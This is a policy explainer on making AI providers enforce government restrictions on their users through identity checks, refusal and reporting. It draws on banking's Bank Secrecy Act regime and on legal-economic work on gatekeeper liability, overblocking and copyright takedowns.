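# Gatekeeper liability for AI providers: making companies enforce government restrictions on their users

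## What it means to make a company police its users

Under gatekeeper liability, the law penalizes a company for failing to prevent wrongdoing by the people it serves. The company is a gatekeeper because the wrongdoer needs its service, and it can prevent the wrong by withholding that service. Banks have worked under rules of this kind for decades. Governments can take the same approach to AI when they want to keep certain people from using a model. Officials often cannot reach those people directly, because they live abroad, use false names or are too many to pursue one by one. So the government tells the company that runs the model to exclude them. In June 2026, for example, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals from two models.

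Lawyers call it deputizing when a government makes a private company carry out enforcement that officials would otherwise do. The government can do this through a statute, an order or informal pressure. The company then enforces a state restriction, which is a rule set by any level of government, in any country, on who may use a service or what they may use it for.

### The chain from chip to user

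Several companies stand between an AI chip factory and the person using a model. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the field into seven stages, including suppliers of training data and marketplaces where a user might buy laboratory equipment. Five actors matter most for rules about who may use a model.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Who buys chips, and how many | Sales of hardware, whatever the buyer plans to do with it |
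| Cloud provider, which rents out computing power | Who rents, how much computing they use and when | The computing on which a customer's models run |
| Provider, which runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it | The account, and the text of requests and answers | One answer, one account or the whole model |
| Reseller, which builds its own product on a provider's model | Its own customers and the setting in which they work | A customer, or a feature of the product |
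| User | The purpose of the request | Their own conduct |

Control is easiest at the top of the supply chain, but also crudest there. Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, by Curl and Rozenshtein's figures, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, so a regulator has very few firms to supervise. But chips have many uses, so an export ban that slows a country's weapons programme also slows its medical research. Cloud providers offer finer control. They bill by use, so they already measure how much computing each customer consumes, and they can revoke access in real time, much as a bank freezes an account. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials with broad authority to cut off computing so quickly could use it against companies that the governing party dislikes.

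Only companies lower in the chain can see what a person is asking for. The provider processes the text of a request, but a reseller may know much more about the person who sent it. A company that sells a drafting tool to law firms, for example, knows which firms they are. When a request comes through a reseller, then, neither company may be able to judge it as well as the two could together. One company can also fill several roles, as Google does by renting out computing, developing models and running its own chatbot. And anyone with the right hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its trained parameters, without going through a provider.

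### Three tasks and three kinds of restriction

Policing users means identifying them, refusing them service, and reporting information about them to the authorities. Identity checks are usually called know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which also cover who owns a customer and how risky that customer is. A company can refuse a single request, an account or a whole group of users.

A law can impose any of these tasks without the others. A shop that sells alcohol checks a customer's age and may refuse the sale, but it tells nobody. A safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content, can block either without knowing who sent the request. A bank can report a customer and still keep serving them. The tasks also differ in the harm a mistake causes. Someone wrongly refused loses a service and usually notices. A wrongful report may lead to an investigation,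 and the person may never learn why.

The restrictions also differ in what a company must know to enforce them. Some apply to certain people, such as foreign nationals, children, or people on a sanctions list. For these, the company needs facts about the user, which a passport or a list can often supply. Others apply to purposes, such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer, and the company has to infer the user's intention, often from very little evidence. A third group applies to content that the law forbids regardless of who asks for it or why, with sexual images of children as the clearest case. For these, the company needs to examine only the output.

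Real cases mix the types. BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches courses on AI safety, gives the example of a model that can find security flaws. A genuine security firm may use it to find holes in a bank's systems so they can be fixed, but an unknown entity in North Korea should not get the same access. Their requests could be identical. Identity matters here mainly as evidence of purpose, and it is weak evidence because a security firm can employ a thief.

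### How a bank does all three

The main US law on the subject is the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires financial institutions to counter money laundering and the financing of terrorism (FDIC, 2026). The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, writes most of the detailed rules. Other countries have similar rules because they follow the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2012), an intergovernmental body. It adopted them in February 2012 and last updated them in June 2026, as an international standard that each country adapts to its own legal and financial system.

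When a small company that imports coffee machines applies for its first account at a US bank, the bank must obtain its name, physical business address and taxpayer number before opening the account. *Subpart B—Programs*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), sets out these requirements. An individual would also have to give a date of birth. The bank then has a reasonable time to verify the information, for example by looking at the company's articles of incorporation or business licence, or by checking with a credit reporting agency. The checks should let the bank form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. Its written procedures must cover cases where it cannot form that belief, including when to decline the account, what the customer may do while checks continue, and when to close an account already open.

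The bank must next identify the people behind the company. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) define a company's beneficial owners as everyone who owns 25% or more of it, directly or indirectly, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. Suppose two holding companies each own half of the importer. Allan owns 60% of the first and Betty 40%. Betty, Carl and Diane each own a third of the second. Allan's indirect share of the importer is then 30%, and Betty's is 20% plus 16⅔%, or 36⅔%. Carl and Diane have 16⅔% each, which is below the threshold. The bank must therefore record Allan, Betty and whoever manages the business. These shares match FinCEN's own worked example. If the importer instead had five equal owners with 20% each, none would meet the ownership test, and the bank would have to record only the manager.

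The bank may rely on what the importer's representative tells it about ownership, unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the answer. It may use a photocopy of a driving licence to verify the identity of an owner who is not present. Banks previously had to repeat these checks for every new account. Under an order of February 2026, FinCEN requires them only when a company opens its first account with a bank, when doubts arise, and when the bank's own risk procedures require them.

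Then the bank asks what the account is for. The importer might say it expects payments from shops in Ohio and will send about $20,000 a month to a supplier in Italy. This information goes into a customer risk profile, which the US rule *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (Federal Register, 2016) describes as a baseline against which the bank assesses later activity. The bank may also rate the customer as low, medium or high risk, but the rule does not require it to.

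The bank must also check whether the customer is on the government's lists of known or suspected terrorists. Sanctions law separately forbids dealings with people and companies on the Treasury's sanctions lists, and it is harsher, since a bank can be fined even if it did not know whom it was serving. Screening against a list is the most mechanical part of the process, though it can still produce false matches when a customer shares a name with someone listed.

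The bank monitors the account for as long as it is open. Eight months in, the importer receives $45,000 from a company in a country where it has no business, and the next day the money leaves for another country. The eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the transaction is designed to evade the Bank Secrecy Act. The bank must also report a transaction of that size if it is out of character for the customer and the bank, after examining the facts, knows of no reasonable explanation. If the importer turns out to have resold surplus machines abroad and can show the invoice, the matter may end there.

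Otherwise the bank sends FinCEN a suspicious activity report within 30 calendar days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 if it has not yet identified a suspect. For ongoing laundering, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. The bank may not tell the importer about the report, and the importer cannot hold the bank liable for filing it. The reporting rule does not require the bank to block the payment or close the account.

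FinCEN and the agencies it delegates to examine banks for compliance. A bank that fails to comply may have broken both the Bank Secrecy Act and general banking law, and penalties range from civil fines to criminal prosecution for wilful violations. Outside sanctions law, most of these duties concern the quality of the bank's procedures, so a bank with sound procedures can serve a launderer without breaking the rules. A rule proposed in April, summarised in FinCEN's *Key Changes Program NPRM* (2026), would go further in this direction. Once a bank had properly set up its programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious deficiencies in how it ran the programme.

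Governments can also put this machinery to new uses, and the US system for detecting criminal money has begun to cover immigration status. In May 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the risks of serving people who are in the United States unlawfully, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026). It instructed the Treasury to propose rules preserving banks' authority to ask about an account holder's immigration status and right to work where these bear on the risk of fraud or other illicit finance. The proposal that followed on November 17 would state explicitly that banks can obtain additional information about a company's beneficial owners to mitigate risk or address supervisory concerns, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). It remains open for comment.

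### Where a prompt differs from a payment

On paper, the bank's routine carries over to AI quite easily. BlueDot Impact lists the equivalent steps for an AI company: asking users for identification and what they intend to do, building a risk profile, monitoring requests and answers, and reporting suspicious activity to the police. Others have proposed similar checks for cloud providers. Like banks, providers have accounts and billing records, can keep logs, and can cut a customer off at once.

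The first difficulty is monitoring. A payment has a sender, a recipient, an amount and a date, so a regulator can write a rule that starts at $5,000, but a prompt is text and has no comparable quantity on which to set a threshold. A question about how a nerve agent affects the body could come from a medical student, a novelist or a poisoner, and the provider may have only the text to tell them apart. Comparing users with their own past behavior also works less well. The coffee importer's $45,000 stood out against eight months of small, regular transfers, whereas someone who uses a general-purpose assistant may ask about tax on Monday and virology on Tuesday without either question being unusual for them.

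Monitoring prompts also exposes more of a person's life than monitoring payments usually does. BlueDot Impact points out that people use chatbots as therapists or close friends, and that linking those conversations to a verified identity creates additional privacy risks.

All such checks make two kinds of error: false positives, where the company treats a legitimate user or request as a violation, and false negatives, where it treats a violation as legitimate. The number of each depends on the check's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of users or requests that violate the restrictions. When the base rate is very low, even an accurate check flags mostly innocent people.

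Suppose that a provider has 10 million users and that 1,000 of them (1 in 10,000) want help with a forbidden purpose. Its check catches 95% of these violators and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It then catches 950 violators and misses 50, but it also flags 99,990 legitimate users, so fewer than 1 in 100 of the people it flags are violators. In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of violators that the check catches and f the share of legitimate users that it wrongly flags, the proportion of flagged users who are violators is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). Even if f fell from 1% to 0.01%, the check would still flag slightly more legitimate users than violators. Curl and Rozenshtein make the same point about online marketplaces and social networks, which handle so many transactions that even low error rates affect millions of them.

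How accurately a company can screen its users depends on the restriction. If a government bars all foreign nationals from a service with customers around the world, the base rate is high and the company can resolve most cases by checking passports. The false positives are then mainly citizens who cannot or will not show one. If the government bars people who intend to build a weapon, the base rate is tiny and no document records their intention.

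## When it makes sense to hold a third party responsible

The law usually punishes the person who did wrong and leaves bystanders alone, but there are exceptions. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman, 2004) gives two examples. A bar can be liable for serving a patron who then injures someone while driving drunk, and a car owner can be liable when someone who borrowed the car causes an accident. The bar could have prevented the accident by refusing the drink, and the owner by keeping the keys, even though neither wanted it to happen.

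*Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) worked out when the law should extend liability to gatekeepers. Kraakman had mainly lawyers and accountants in mind, since a company often needs their help to commit fraud.

Kraakman contrasts gatekeepers with whistleblowers. Suppose an accountant discovers that a client has invented half its sales. The accountant can be a whistleblower and tell the regulator, but the fraud continues until the regulator acts. A gatekeeper would instead refuse to certify the accounts. The client then cannot lawfully publish its annual report, because US law requires public companies to obtain that certificate first. The refusal works without officials' help, but only if the client cannot find another accountant who will certify the accounts.

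Gatekeeping can be easy or hard. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) uses Kraakman's distinction between a bouncer, who turns people away on simple grounds, and a chaperone, who knows a client well and monitors and influences what the client does. An AI provider acts as a bouncer when it refuses accounts from a sanctioned country. It would have to chaperone millions of people it doesn't know to notice when a series of innocent-looking chemistry questions is leading towards a weapon.

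Kraakman gave four criteria for deciding when the law should compel gatekeeping, which Zittrain quotes:

1. There is "serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter". If the threat of a fine or prison would stop the wrongdoer, the state has no need to involve anyone else.
2. There are "missing or inadequate private gatekeeping incentives". A company that already excludes wrongdoers for its own reasons needs no legal push.
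3. There are "gatekeepers who can and will prevent misconduct reliably", and they can do so "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers". A refusal achieves little if the wrongdoer can buy the same service next door.
4. There are "gatekeepers whom legal rules can induce to detect misconduct at reasonable cost".

He also weighed the harm that policing does to innocent third parties, such as friction between a gatekeeper and its honest clients. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that this tradition still treats the people being policed mainly as sources of misconduct, and neglects their rights to privacy and free expression. This matters because a right may rule out some kinds of policing even when their benefits outweigh the harm they do.

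One of Kraakman's own examples shows how hard the criteria are to meet. In 1986 he mentioned proposals to penalize employers who hire people without the right to work. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* (2006) later said that efforts to enlist employers in immigration enforcement had chronically failed. Employers can refuse to hire someone, but those who want cheap labor have little reason to look closely at a worker's papers, so the words "and will" in the third criterion matter as much as "can". The article proposed rewarding other people, including informants and even the workers themselves, for checking on the employers.

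### From accountants to internet companies

The internet made gatekeeper liability more attractive to lawmakers because it let individuals do serious harm anonymously and from a distance. Lichtman and Posner (2004) question why US law made internet service providers largely immune from liability for viruses and other malicious code. A virus writer may be anonymous, abroad or penniless, but the service provider has an address and assets, and it carries the malicious traffic. They deliberately leave open whether liability should be strict or based on negligence.

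Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its customers cause even if it took reasonable care, while under negligence it pays only if it didn't. Economists have generally preferred strict liability for people who cause harm directly, because someone who must pay for all the harm they cause will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and give up activities that do more harm than good.

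Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?*, showed why this reasoning fails for third parties. In April 2000 the rock group Metallica sued Yale University because Yale's students were using its network to share music through Napster. Yale promptly blocked Napster. It would have had to pay for the infringement, but it gained almost nothing from the students' music, including what they shared lawfully. A company that bears the full cost of its users' wrongs but receives only a small part of the value of their legitimate activity will monitor and block too much.

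Some economists argue that competition would prevent overblocking, since users would leave a company that blocked too much. Hamdani replies that users and companies cannot negotiate over every blocked item, and that the gap between their interests varies with the business. An auction site that earns a percentage of each sale loses money when it removes a legitimate listing, while a university that provides free internet access loses nothing by blocking legitimate material. By the same logic, an AI provider that charges for each request has more reason to avoid mistaken refusals than one serving free accounts, although the fee may be a tiny fraction of what an answer is worth to the customer.

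Hamdani suggests three ways to correct the problem. The state can keep strict liability but reduce the penalties, which works only where the company loses something each time it blocks a legitimate item. It can regulate the terms between companies and their users. Or it can decide how much monitoring is enough, either in detailed rules or through a negligence standard that courts apply.

### When honest customers pay for dishonest ones

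Liability affects what gatekeepers charge as well as whom they refuse to serve. *Gatekeeper Liability* (Hamdani 2003) considers a gatekeeper that passes its expected liability on to its clients through higher prices. If the gatekeeper cannot tell honest clients from wrongdoers, it charges them all the same increase, which may drive out honest clients before it deters wrongdoers.

Suppose a service has 1,000 customers and costs $200 a year per customer to run. Ten of the customers are wrongdoers, and the company must pay $10,000 a year for the harm each one does. To break even, it has to spread the $100,000 of liability over all its customers, which raises the annual fee to $300. The wrongdoers would pay up to $2,000. Whether the other 990 stay depends on how much the service is worth to them.

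| The most that honest customers would pay | Who stays | Final yearly fee |
|---|---|---|
| All 990 would pay $400 | Everyone | $300 |
| 400 would pay $250, and 590 would pay $400 | 590 honest customers and all ten wrongdoers | About $367 |
| 400 would pay $250, and 590 would pay $350 | Nobody | None |

In the middle case, 400 honest people give up a service that was worth more to them than it cost to provide, and every wrongdoer remains. In the last case, the same 400 people leave, which raises the fee to $367 and drives out the other honest customers. The company would then have to charge the ten wrongdoers $10,200 each, so they leave too, and no customers remain. Hamdani's analysis allows for all three outcomes.

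Better detection changes the result. If the company could identify and exclude eight of the wrongdoers without affecting other customers, its liability would fall to $20,000 and its fee to about $220, plus the cost of the checks. All the honest customers would stay. The case for liability therefore depends heavily on whether the gatekeeper can distinguish wrongdoers from honest customers. Hamdani considers the incentive to monitor the main benefit of liability.

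### Large firms as enforcers

Accountants have an obvious weakness as gatekeepers because the clients they are supposed to police also pay them. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists this among the well-known flaws of gatekeeper liability, along with the risk that gatekeepers will put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing.

*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo 2020) describes a newer arrangement in which the enforcer has more power than the business it polices. US agencies have required some of the largest companies to police their business partners. Facebook must monitor the privacy practices of app developers, for instance, and American Express must watch independent debt collectors and call centers for deceptive practices. The large company's contracts give it the right to inspect its partners, and it punishes violations, if necessary by ending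 the relationship. Facebook can replace an auditor that refuses to certify its privacy practices, but an app developer that loses access to Facebook may have no alternative.

An AI provider has this kind of power over most of its users. No single subscriber pays enough to influence it, though a reseller that brings in millions of dollars might. Van Loo sees some advantages in using such companies, since an agency can supervise a few large firms more easily than a new profession of inspectors, and firms that sell to the public may respond to public complaints. But the companies decide without the consultation and openness expected of a regulator, and courts rarely review their decisions. Van Loo considers the practice too new to endorse.

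Kristin Hickman, who reviewed the article for the online journal Jotwell in 2020, points out that there is little evidence on when this kind of enforcement works, even though it happens on a large scale. Facebook, for example, has far more compliance reviewers than its main regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, has staff. She also reports that Van Loo worries companies will comply only superficially, and that he predicts some will bring outsourced work in-house to avoid answering for other companies. An AI provider that had to answer for its resellers' customers might similarly decide to sell only its own products.

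### Choosing which company should answer

When several companies could prevent the same wrong, lawyers and economists usually want to place the duty on the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Curl and Rozenshtein include this among seven factors for designing AI rules. That cost should include costs to other people. A cloud provider can shut down a university's computers with one command, but that does not make it the least-cost avoider of one student's misconduct, because the shutdown would disrupt everyone else at the university.

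Whether the provider or a reseller is better placed to enforce a restriction depends on the restriction. If a government bars companies owned by a sanctioned businessman from using a model, a reseller with 300 law firms as customers has a signed contract with each and could check their ownership in a few days, while the provider may see only the reseller's account. But the provider is better placed to block instructions for growing a dangerous virus, because it can build one safety classifier and run it on every answer it generates for all its resellers. Otherwise, each reseller would need its own classifier.

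Enforcing restrictions on what customers use AI for often requires the provider and the reseller to pool what they know. *Multiple Gatekeepers* (Tuch, 2010) criticizes earlier research for assuming that one gatekeeper acts alone, when business deals usually involve several who depend on one another. If each company assumes that the other is checking, neither may do it. If both are fully liable, they may duplicate the work and charge the customer for it twice. A contract can divide the job, with the reseller verifying its customers and the provider checking the text, but the law must then specify who pays when a wrongdoer gets past both.

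### How AI providers measure up

Holding a third party responsible can make sense when penalties cannot deter the offender. A penalty deters only if the gain from a crime is smaller than the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Someone who expects to make $50,000 from an AI-assisted fraud, with a 1% chance of conviction, would have to face a fine of more than $5 million, which few people could pay. Prison can make up some of the difference, but only for offenders the police can catch, and it may not deter someone planning a mass killing who expects to die. Harsher laws alone do not solve the problem. In 1997 the US Congress made it a crime to share copyrighted works online even without seeking a profit, but Zittrain notes that, without more money for enforcement, this was not enough to bring infringement back to its earlier level.

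This is a good argument for involving providers when someone wants to use a model to kill people or attack a power grid. It applies less well to restrictions on who may use a model at all. Kraakman wrote of "serious misconduct", but a foreign national who uses a forbidden model to correct an essay has hurt nobody. Officials can reply that they have to exclude both the essay writer and the spy because they cannot tell them apart. But then the rule's only benefit is stopping spies, and the loss to everyone else it excludes has to be weighed against that benefit.

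**Private incentives that fall short.** AI providers already have reasons to exclude some users. Spam and stolen credit cards cost them money directly, and no company wants the public to know that its product helped a bomber. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) recounts that courts and legislatures relied on similar incentives when they shielded online platforms from liability, but it calls it speculation that platforms would police bad actors voluntarily.

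A company's incentive to prevent the worst harms is too small. A company worth $200 billion cannot lose more than that, even if its product contributes to a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Liability after the disaster has the same limit, because a court cannot collect more than the company is worth. For gatekeeper liability to help with harms this large, it has to penalize companies for inadequate checks, before any disaster happens.

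Badly designed liability can also weaken companies' existing incentives to monitor their users. Zittrain describes two early US cases about defamatory messages that subscribers posted on online services. In 1991 a court found CompuServe not liable because it mistakenly believed the company could not screen what people uploaded. In 1995 another court held Prodigy to the stricter standard of a newspaper because the company screened messages, and acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by screening less. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision by statute the following year. A rule that made AI providers liable only for violations they noticed would likewise give them a reason not to look for them.

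A provider has no commercial reason to turn away a paying customer because of their nationality, so it probably won't unless the law requires it to.

**Substitutes.** Only a handful of companies sell access to the most capable models. This is a strong reason to deputize them, because officials can supervise a few companies much more easily than they can pursue thousands of anonymous users. If a dangerous task requires one of those models, a refusal by all of the companies would stop it.

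But five companies also give a wrongdoer five chances. If each independently refuses 95% of wrongdoers, all five will refuse the same person about 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so about 23% of wrongdoers will get past at least one. More generally, if each of n providers refuses a share p, the chance of getting past at least one is 1 − pⁿ. Real attempts are not independent. Providers can lower that chance by sharing information about banned users, while a wrongdoer who learns from each refusal can raise it. One comparable provider in a country without the restriction, or a comparable open-weight model, could give most of the wrongdoers refused elsewhere what they wanted.

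Substitutes are less of a problem for auditors because the law requires an auditor's signature. No similar law requires people to get their answers from a licensed AI provider. Making providers police their users therefore works best while only a few companies' models have the ability being restricted. It makes much less sense for tasks that a freely available model can do just as well. Even if other models later gain the ability, the delay may be valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems or prepare a vaccine.

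**Detection at a reasonable cost.** The provider often has the only complete record of what a user asked and what the model answered. Police would need that record to watch for dangerous requests, and by the time they had a reason to ask for it, the user might already have the information. The provider can check the text before it sends the answer.

However, a provider's record of its users' requests is less informative than it looks. Hamdani observed that internet companies usually have the technical means to stop both legitimate and illegitimate activity, so what matters is how well they can tell the two apart. The same is true of AI providers, since someone defending a computer system and someone trying to steal from it may send identical requests. A wrongdoer can also split a project among several providers so that no company's logs contain the whole plan, and one who goes through a reseller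 may appear to the provider only as a customer number.

Rare but catastrophic harms can still justify a great deal of checking. Suppose that checks cost 10 million users an average of $5 a year each in money, time and lost answers, or $50 million in total. If the disaster they guard against would cost $100 billion, the checks are worth it when they reduce its yearly probability by 1 in 2,000. Supporters of deputizing can fairly argue that even an unimpressive system might achieve that, but nobody knows whether it does. The disaster is so rare that many years without one would look the same whether or not the checks worked, so a regulator could go on demanding more of them indefinitely. The $5 is also only an average, and most users might notice nothing while some lose the service completely.

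Gatekeeper liability is less burdensome when the provider needs only a simple fact about the user, such as their age. In *Tort Liability for Failure to Age Gate*, Lawrence, Frischmann and Sholkoff (2025) propose that AI services and other apps should be liable for harm to minors if they fail to take reasonable steps to keep minors out. A service could also admit minors under suitable protections, such as more private default settings or genuine parental consent. Hidden intentions cause fewer difficulties in these cases because the law is trying to protect the child using the service, although a determined teenager can still look for another app.

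Deputizing AI providers therefore makes sense for a fairly small class of restrictions, those aimed at severe harms that require a scarce capability and leave recognizable signs in the text. Nationality rules are easier to enforce, but most of the conduct they prevent is harmless. For everyday crimes such as fraud, the user usually has too many alternatives.

### Gatekeepers that certify AI companies

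*AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) uses the phrase "AI gatekeeper" in a different sense, for firms that check whether companies building or using AI comply with the law. They include established auditors and law firms, new specialist companies, and officially accredited bodies. New York City, for example, requires an independent bias audit when employers use certain hiring algorithms.

Langenbucher argues against strict liability for these certifiers. Even AI researchers do not agree on what "fairness" or "explainability" means, and the relevant laws are new, vague and still changing, so a certifier could not know what it would be liable for. The public may also assume that a certificate covers much more than the narrow question the certifier examined. Certifiers facing lawsuits they could not reasonably defend would monitor excessively and inefficiently. She recommends that they disclose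 their testing methods, meet accreditation and independence requirements, and work with structures like an audit committee inside the client company. Accounting law has been similarly cautious, and neither the United States nor Germany made auditors strictly liable to investors, even after the frauds at Enron and Wirecard.

Some of this applies equally to providers that police their users. A ban on helping with "dangerous research" would be as hard to interpret as a duty to ensure fairness, and strict liability for breaking it would encourage the same excessive caution. But the commercial pressures are almost opposite. A certifier wants repeat business, and Langenbucher warns that new firms without a reputation to lose may approve too much. A provider has a reason to refuse too many people, because it risks a penalty if it serves someone it shouldn't and loses perhaps $20 a month if it turns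 away a legitimate user.

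## Why private enforcers refuse too much

Over-compliance means refusing, removing or reporting more than the law requires, in order to avoid liability. Yale did this when it blocked Napster, which cut off lawful music along with unlawful music. A simple model shows how large the problem can be and when it disappears.

### Two cutoffs

Suppose a provider earns m a year from a user, after the cost of serving them. The user misuses the service with probability p, and the provider then pays L in fines or damages. A provider that cares only about profit refuses any user whose expected liability, pL, exceeds m, which means anyone whose probability of misuse is above m/L.

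The provider ignores two things that matter to society: the full harm, H, which may differ from L, and v, the benefit the user gets beyond the price they pay. Refusal makes society better off only when pH > m + v, so society's cutoff for p is (m + v)/H.

Suppose a provider earns $50 from each user, and the service is worth a further $450 to the user. A misuse would do $10 million of harm, and the law makes the provider pay for all of it. The provider refuses anyone whose risk of misuse is above 5 in a million, because the expected liability is then more than the $50 it earns. Refusing a user would benefit society only if the risk were above 50 in a million, because the user's $450 is lost as well.

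Now imagine 100,000 users who each pose a risk of 20 in a million. On average, two of them will misuse the service and together cause $20 million of harm. Serving the whole group is worth $50 million, but the provider receives only $5 million of that, so it turns them all away. Its refusal prevents $20 million of harm but gives up $50 million of benefits.

The gap comes entirely from v. When the provider pays for the full harm, society's cutoff is (m + v)/m times the provider's, or ten times in this example. The ratio grows as m shrinks, and the provider's cutoff is zero for an account that will never earn it anything. The same imbalance can lead a provider to set a safety classifier too strictly, or a bank to drop a whole class of customers or report too many of them.

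Excluding a wrongdoer's own benefit from v, as one might argue we should, hardly matters at these risks, since 20 millionths of $450 is less than a cent. Benefits to other people matter much more. If a doctor uses a model to treat patients better, neither the provider nor the doctor receives most of the value, so the gap between the two cutoffs is even wider.

### Why the right penalty is hard to find

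A smaller penalty can correct the problem. The two cutoffs match when L = Hm/(m + v), which is $1 million in this example. A regulator could learn m from the provider's accounts, but v differs between users who pay the same price, and nobody can observe it directly. The table shows three users who each bring the provider $50, with the same potential harm of $10 million.

| User's own benefit (v) | Society's cutoff | Provider's cutoff if L is $1 million | Penalty that would match them |
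|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 10 in a million | 50 in a million | $5 million |
| $450 | 50 in a million | 50 in a million | $1 million |
| $49,950 | 5,000 in a million | 50 in a million | $10,000 |

With a penalty of $1 million, the provider would be too lenient with the first user and far too strict with the third. The regulator would also have to estimate H before the harm occurred. If L is paid as damages, $1 million would cover only a tenth of the victims' losses.

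The provider could instead charge risky users more. When L is $10 million, a user with a risk of 20 in a million creates $200 of expected liability. If the provider raised that user's price by $150, it would break even, and the user would still keep $300 of the $450 benefit. If it could do this for everyone, it would refuse only when pL exceeded m + v, which is society's cutoff when L equals H. But it would have to know each user's risk and how much each would pay. A student may not be able to afford what an answer is worth, and where a state restriction bars someone outright, the provider can't legally serve them at any price.

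In this model, providers can also police too little. Suppose the authorities trace only one misuse in 50 back to the provider. The provider's expected penalty for a misuse falls from $10 million to $200,000, and its cutoff for refusing a user rises to a 250-in-a-million chance of misuse, five times society's cutoff. It would then accept users who each create up to $2,500 of expected harm, for a service worth $500.

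### How the legal standard changes the result

These calculations assume strict liability, but other standards make the provider pay only in some cases. The next table compares how a provider would treat two users whose risks of misuse are 20 in a million and 100 in a million. Serving either user brings the provider $50 and is worth $500 in total, and a misuse would cost $10 million. Ideally, the provider would serve the first user and refuse the second.

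| Legal standard | Expected liability for the first user | Expected liability for the second user | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $200 | $1,000 | Refuses both |
| Negligence, with a clear limit of 50 in a million | $0 | $1,000 | Serves the first, refuses the second |
| Negligence, with a vague limit (a 40% chance that a court objects to serving the first user, 90% for the second) | $80 | $900 | Refuses both |
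| Liability only with knowledge, before anyone has complained | $0 | $0 | Serves both |

Clear negligence rules work best here because the provider knows it will owe nothing if it stays within the limit. But lawmakers need to know v and H to set the limit correctly, just as they do to set a penalty. If they chose 5 in a million, they would reproduce the result of strict liability. The cost of complying can also lead a provider to refuse users. If the law required a $60 check on every user, a provider that earned $50 from each would stop serving them unless it could raise its price, even though the check costs far less than the service is worth.

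Many laws ask only for "reasonable" care, and a company cannot be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable. The provider in the third row thinks it would probably win a case about the first user. It still refuses, because if its chance of losing is above 25%, its expected loss is more than the $50 it would earn.

Vagueness does not always make companies too cautious. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, showed that it pushes them in two directions at once. A company that may escape liability has less reason to be careful, but each extra bit of care also improves its chance of escaping. If x is how much risk the company takes, h(x) the expected harm and F(x) the chance that a court holds it liable, the balance at the socially best level of risk depends on the sign of

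[1 − F(x)]h′(x) − F′(x)h(x),

where h′ and F′ are the rates at which the harm and the chance of liability rise with x. A positive result means that the company takes too much risk, and a negative one means that it takes too little.

Suppose a provider is exactly as lenient as society would like. Its users cause $20 million of expected harm a year, and there is a 50% chance that a court will find it too lenient and make it pay for all of that harm. Relaxing its checks slightly would add $1 million of harm. The provider would expect to avoid paying for half of that, or $500,000, which gives it a reason to relax. But relaxing would also raise its chance of losing in court by five percentage points, adding $1 million (5% of $20 million) to its expected costs, so it tightens its checks instead. If the chance of losing rose by only one point, the added cost would be $200,000 and the provider would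 relax.

This overturned standard advice in the economics of law, which was to divide the penalty by the probability of punishment. In the first case above, that advice would double the penalty because the company loses half the time. Calfee and Craswell's formula would cut it to two thirds of the harm. They found that companies may well overcomply even when courts err equally often in both directions. If a company pays only for the harm beyond what lawful conduct would have caused, a slight breach costs it very little, so the pressure to overcomply disappears, though the company may still undercomply.

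Their model assumes that the company receives all the benefits of its activity. An AI provider's users receive much of the benefit of its service, so the provider has a reason to be too cautious even when the rules are clear, and vague rules give it a second reason.

Making a company liable only for violations it knows about discourages it from looking for them, the problem that the Prodigy case raised. A complaint gives the company that knowledge, so it then risks the full penalty over a single item that earns it almost nothing. US copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work infringed. At that maximum, a website that earned $1 from a video would be better off removing it if the complaint had more than a 1 in 150,000 chance of being right.

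### Copyright notices

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives online services a safe harbour from liability if they take specified steps. To qualify, a service that hosts other people's material must promptly remove an item when a copyright owner sends a notice about it, and search engines must do the same with links. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen services and notice senders for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*. Most of the services said they removed material even when they were unsure that the claim was sound, and four had removed everything they received notices about. One service that reviewed borderline cases described each decision to leave material up as "betting the company".

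A service that wrongly keeps an infringing item may owe statutory damages, while someone who sends a false notice owes only the losses the other side can prove. Users can object by sending a counter notice, but to keep its protection the service must then wait at least ten days before restoring the material. Only one of the companies and groups interviewed received more than a handful of counter notices a year. Services with few notices and loyal users were more willing to question doubtful claims, partly because they depended on their users' goodwill. This fits the model, in which goodwill raises what a company loses by removing something.

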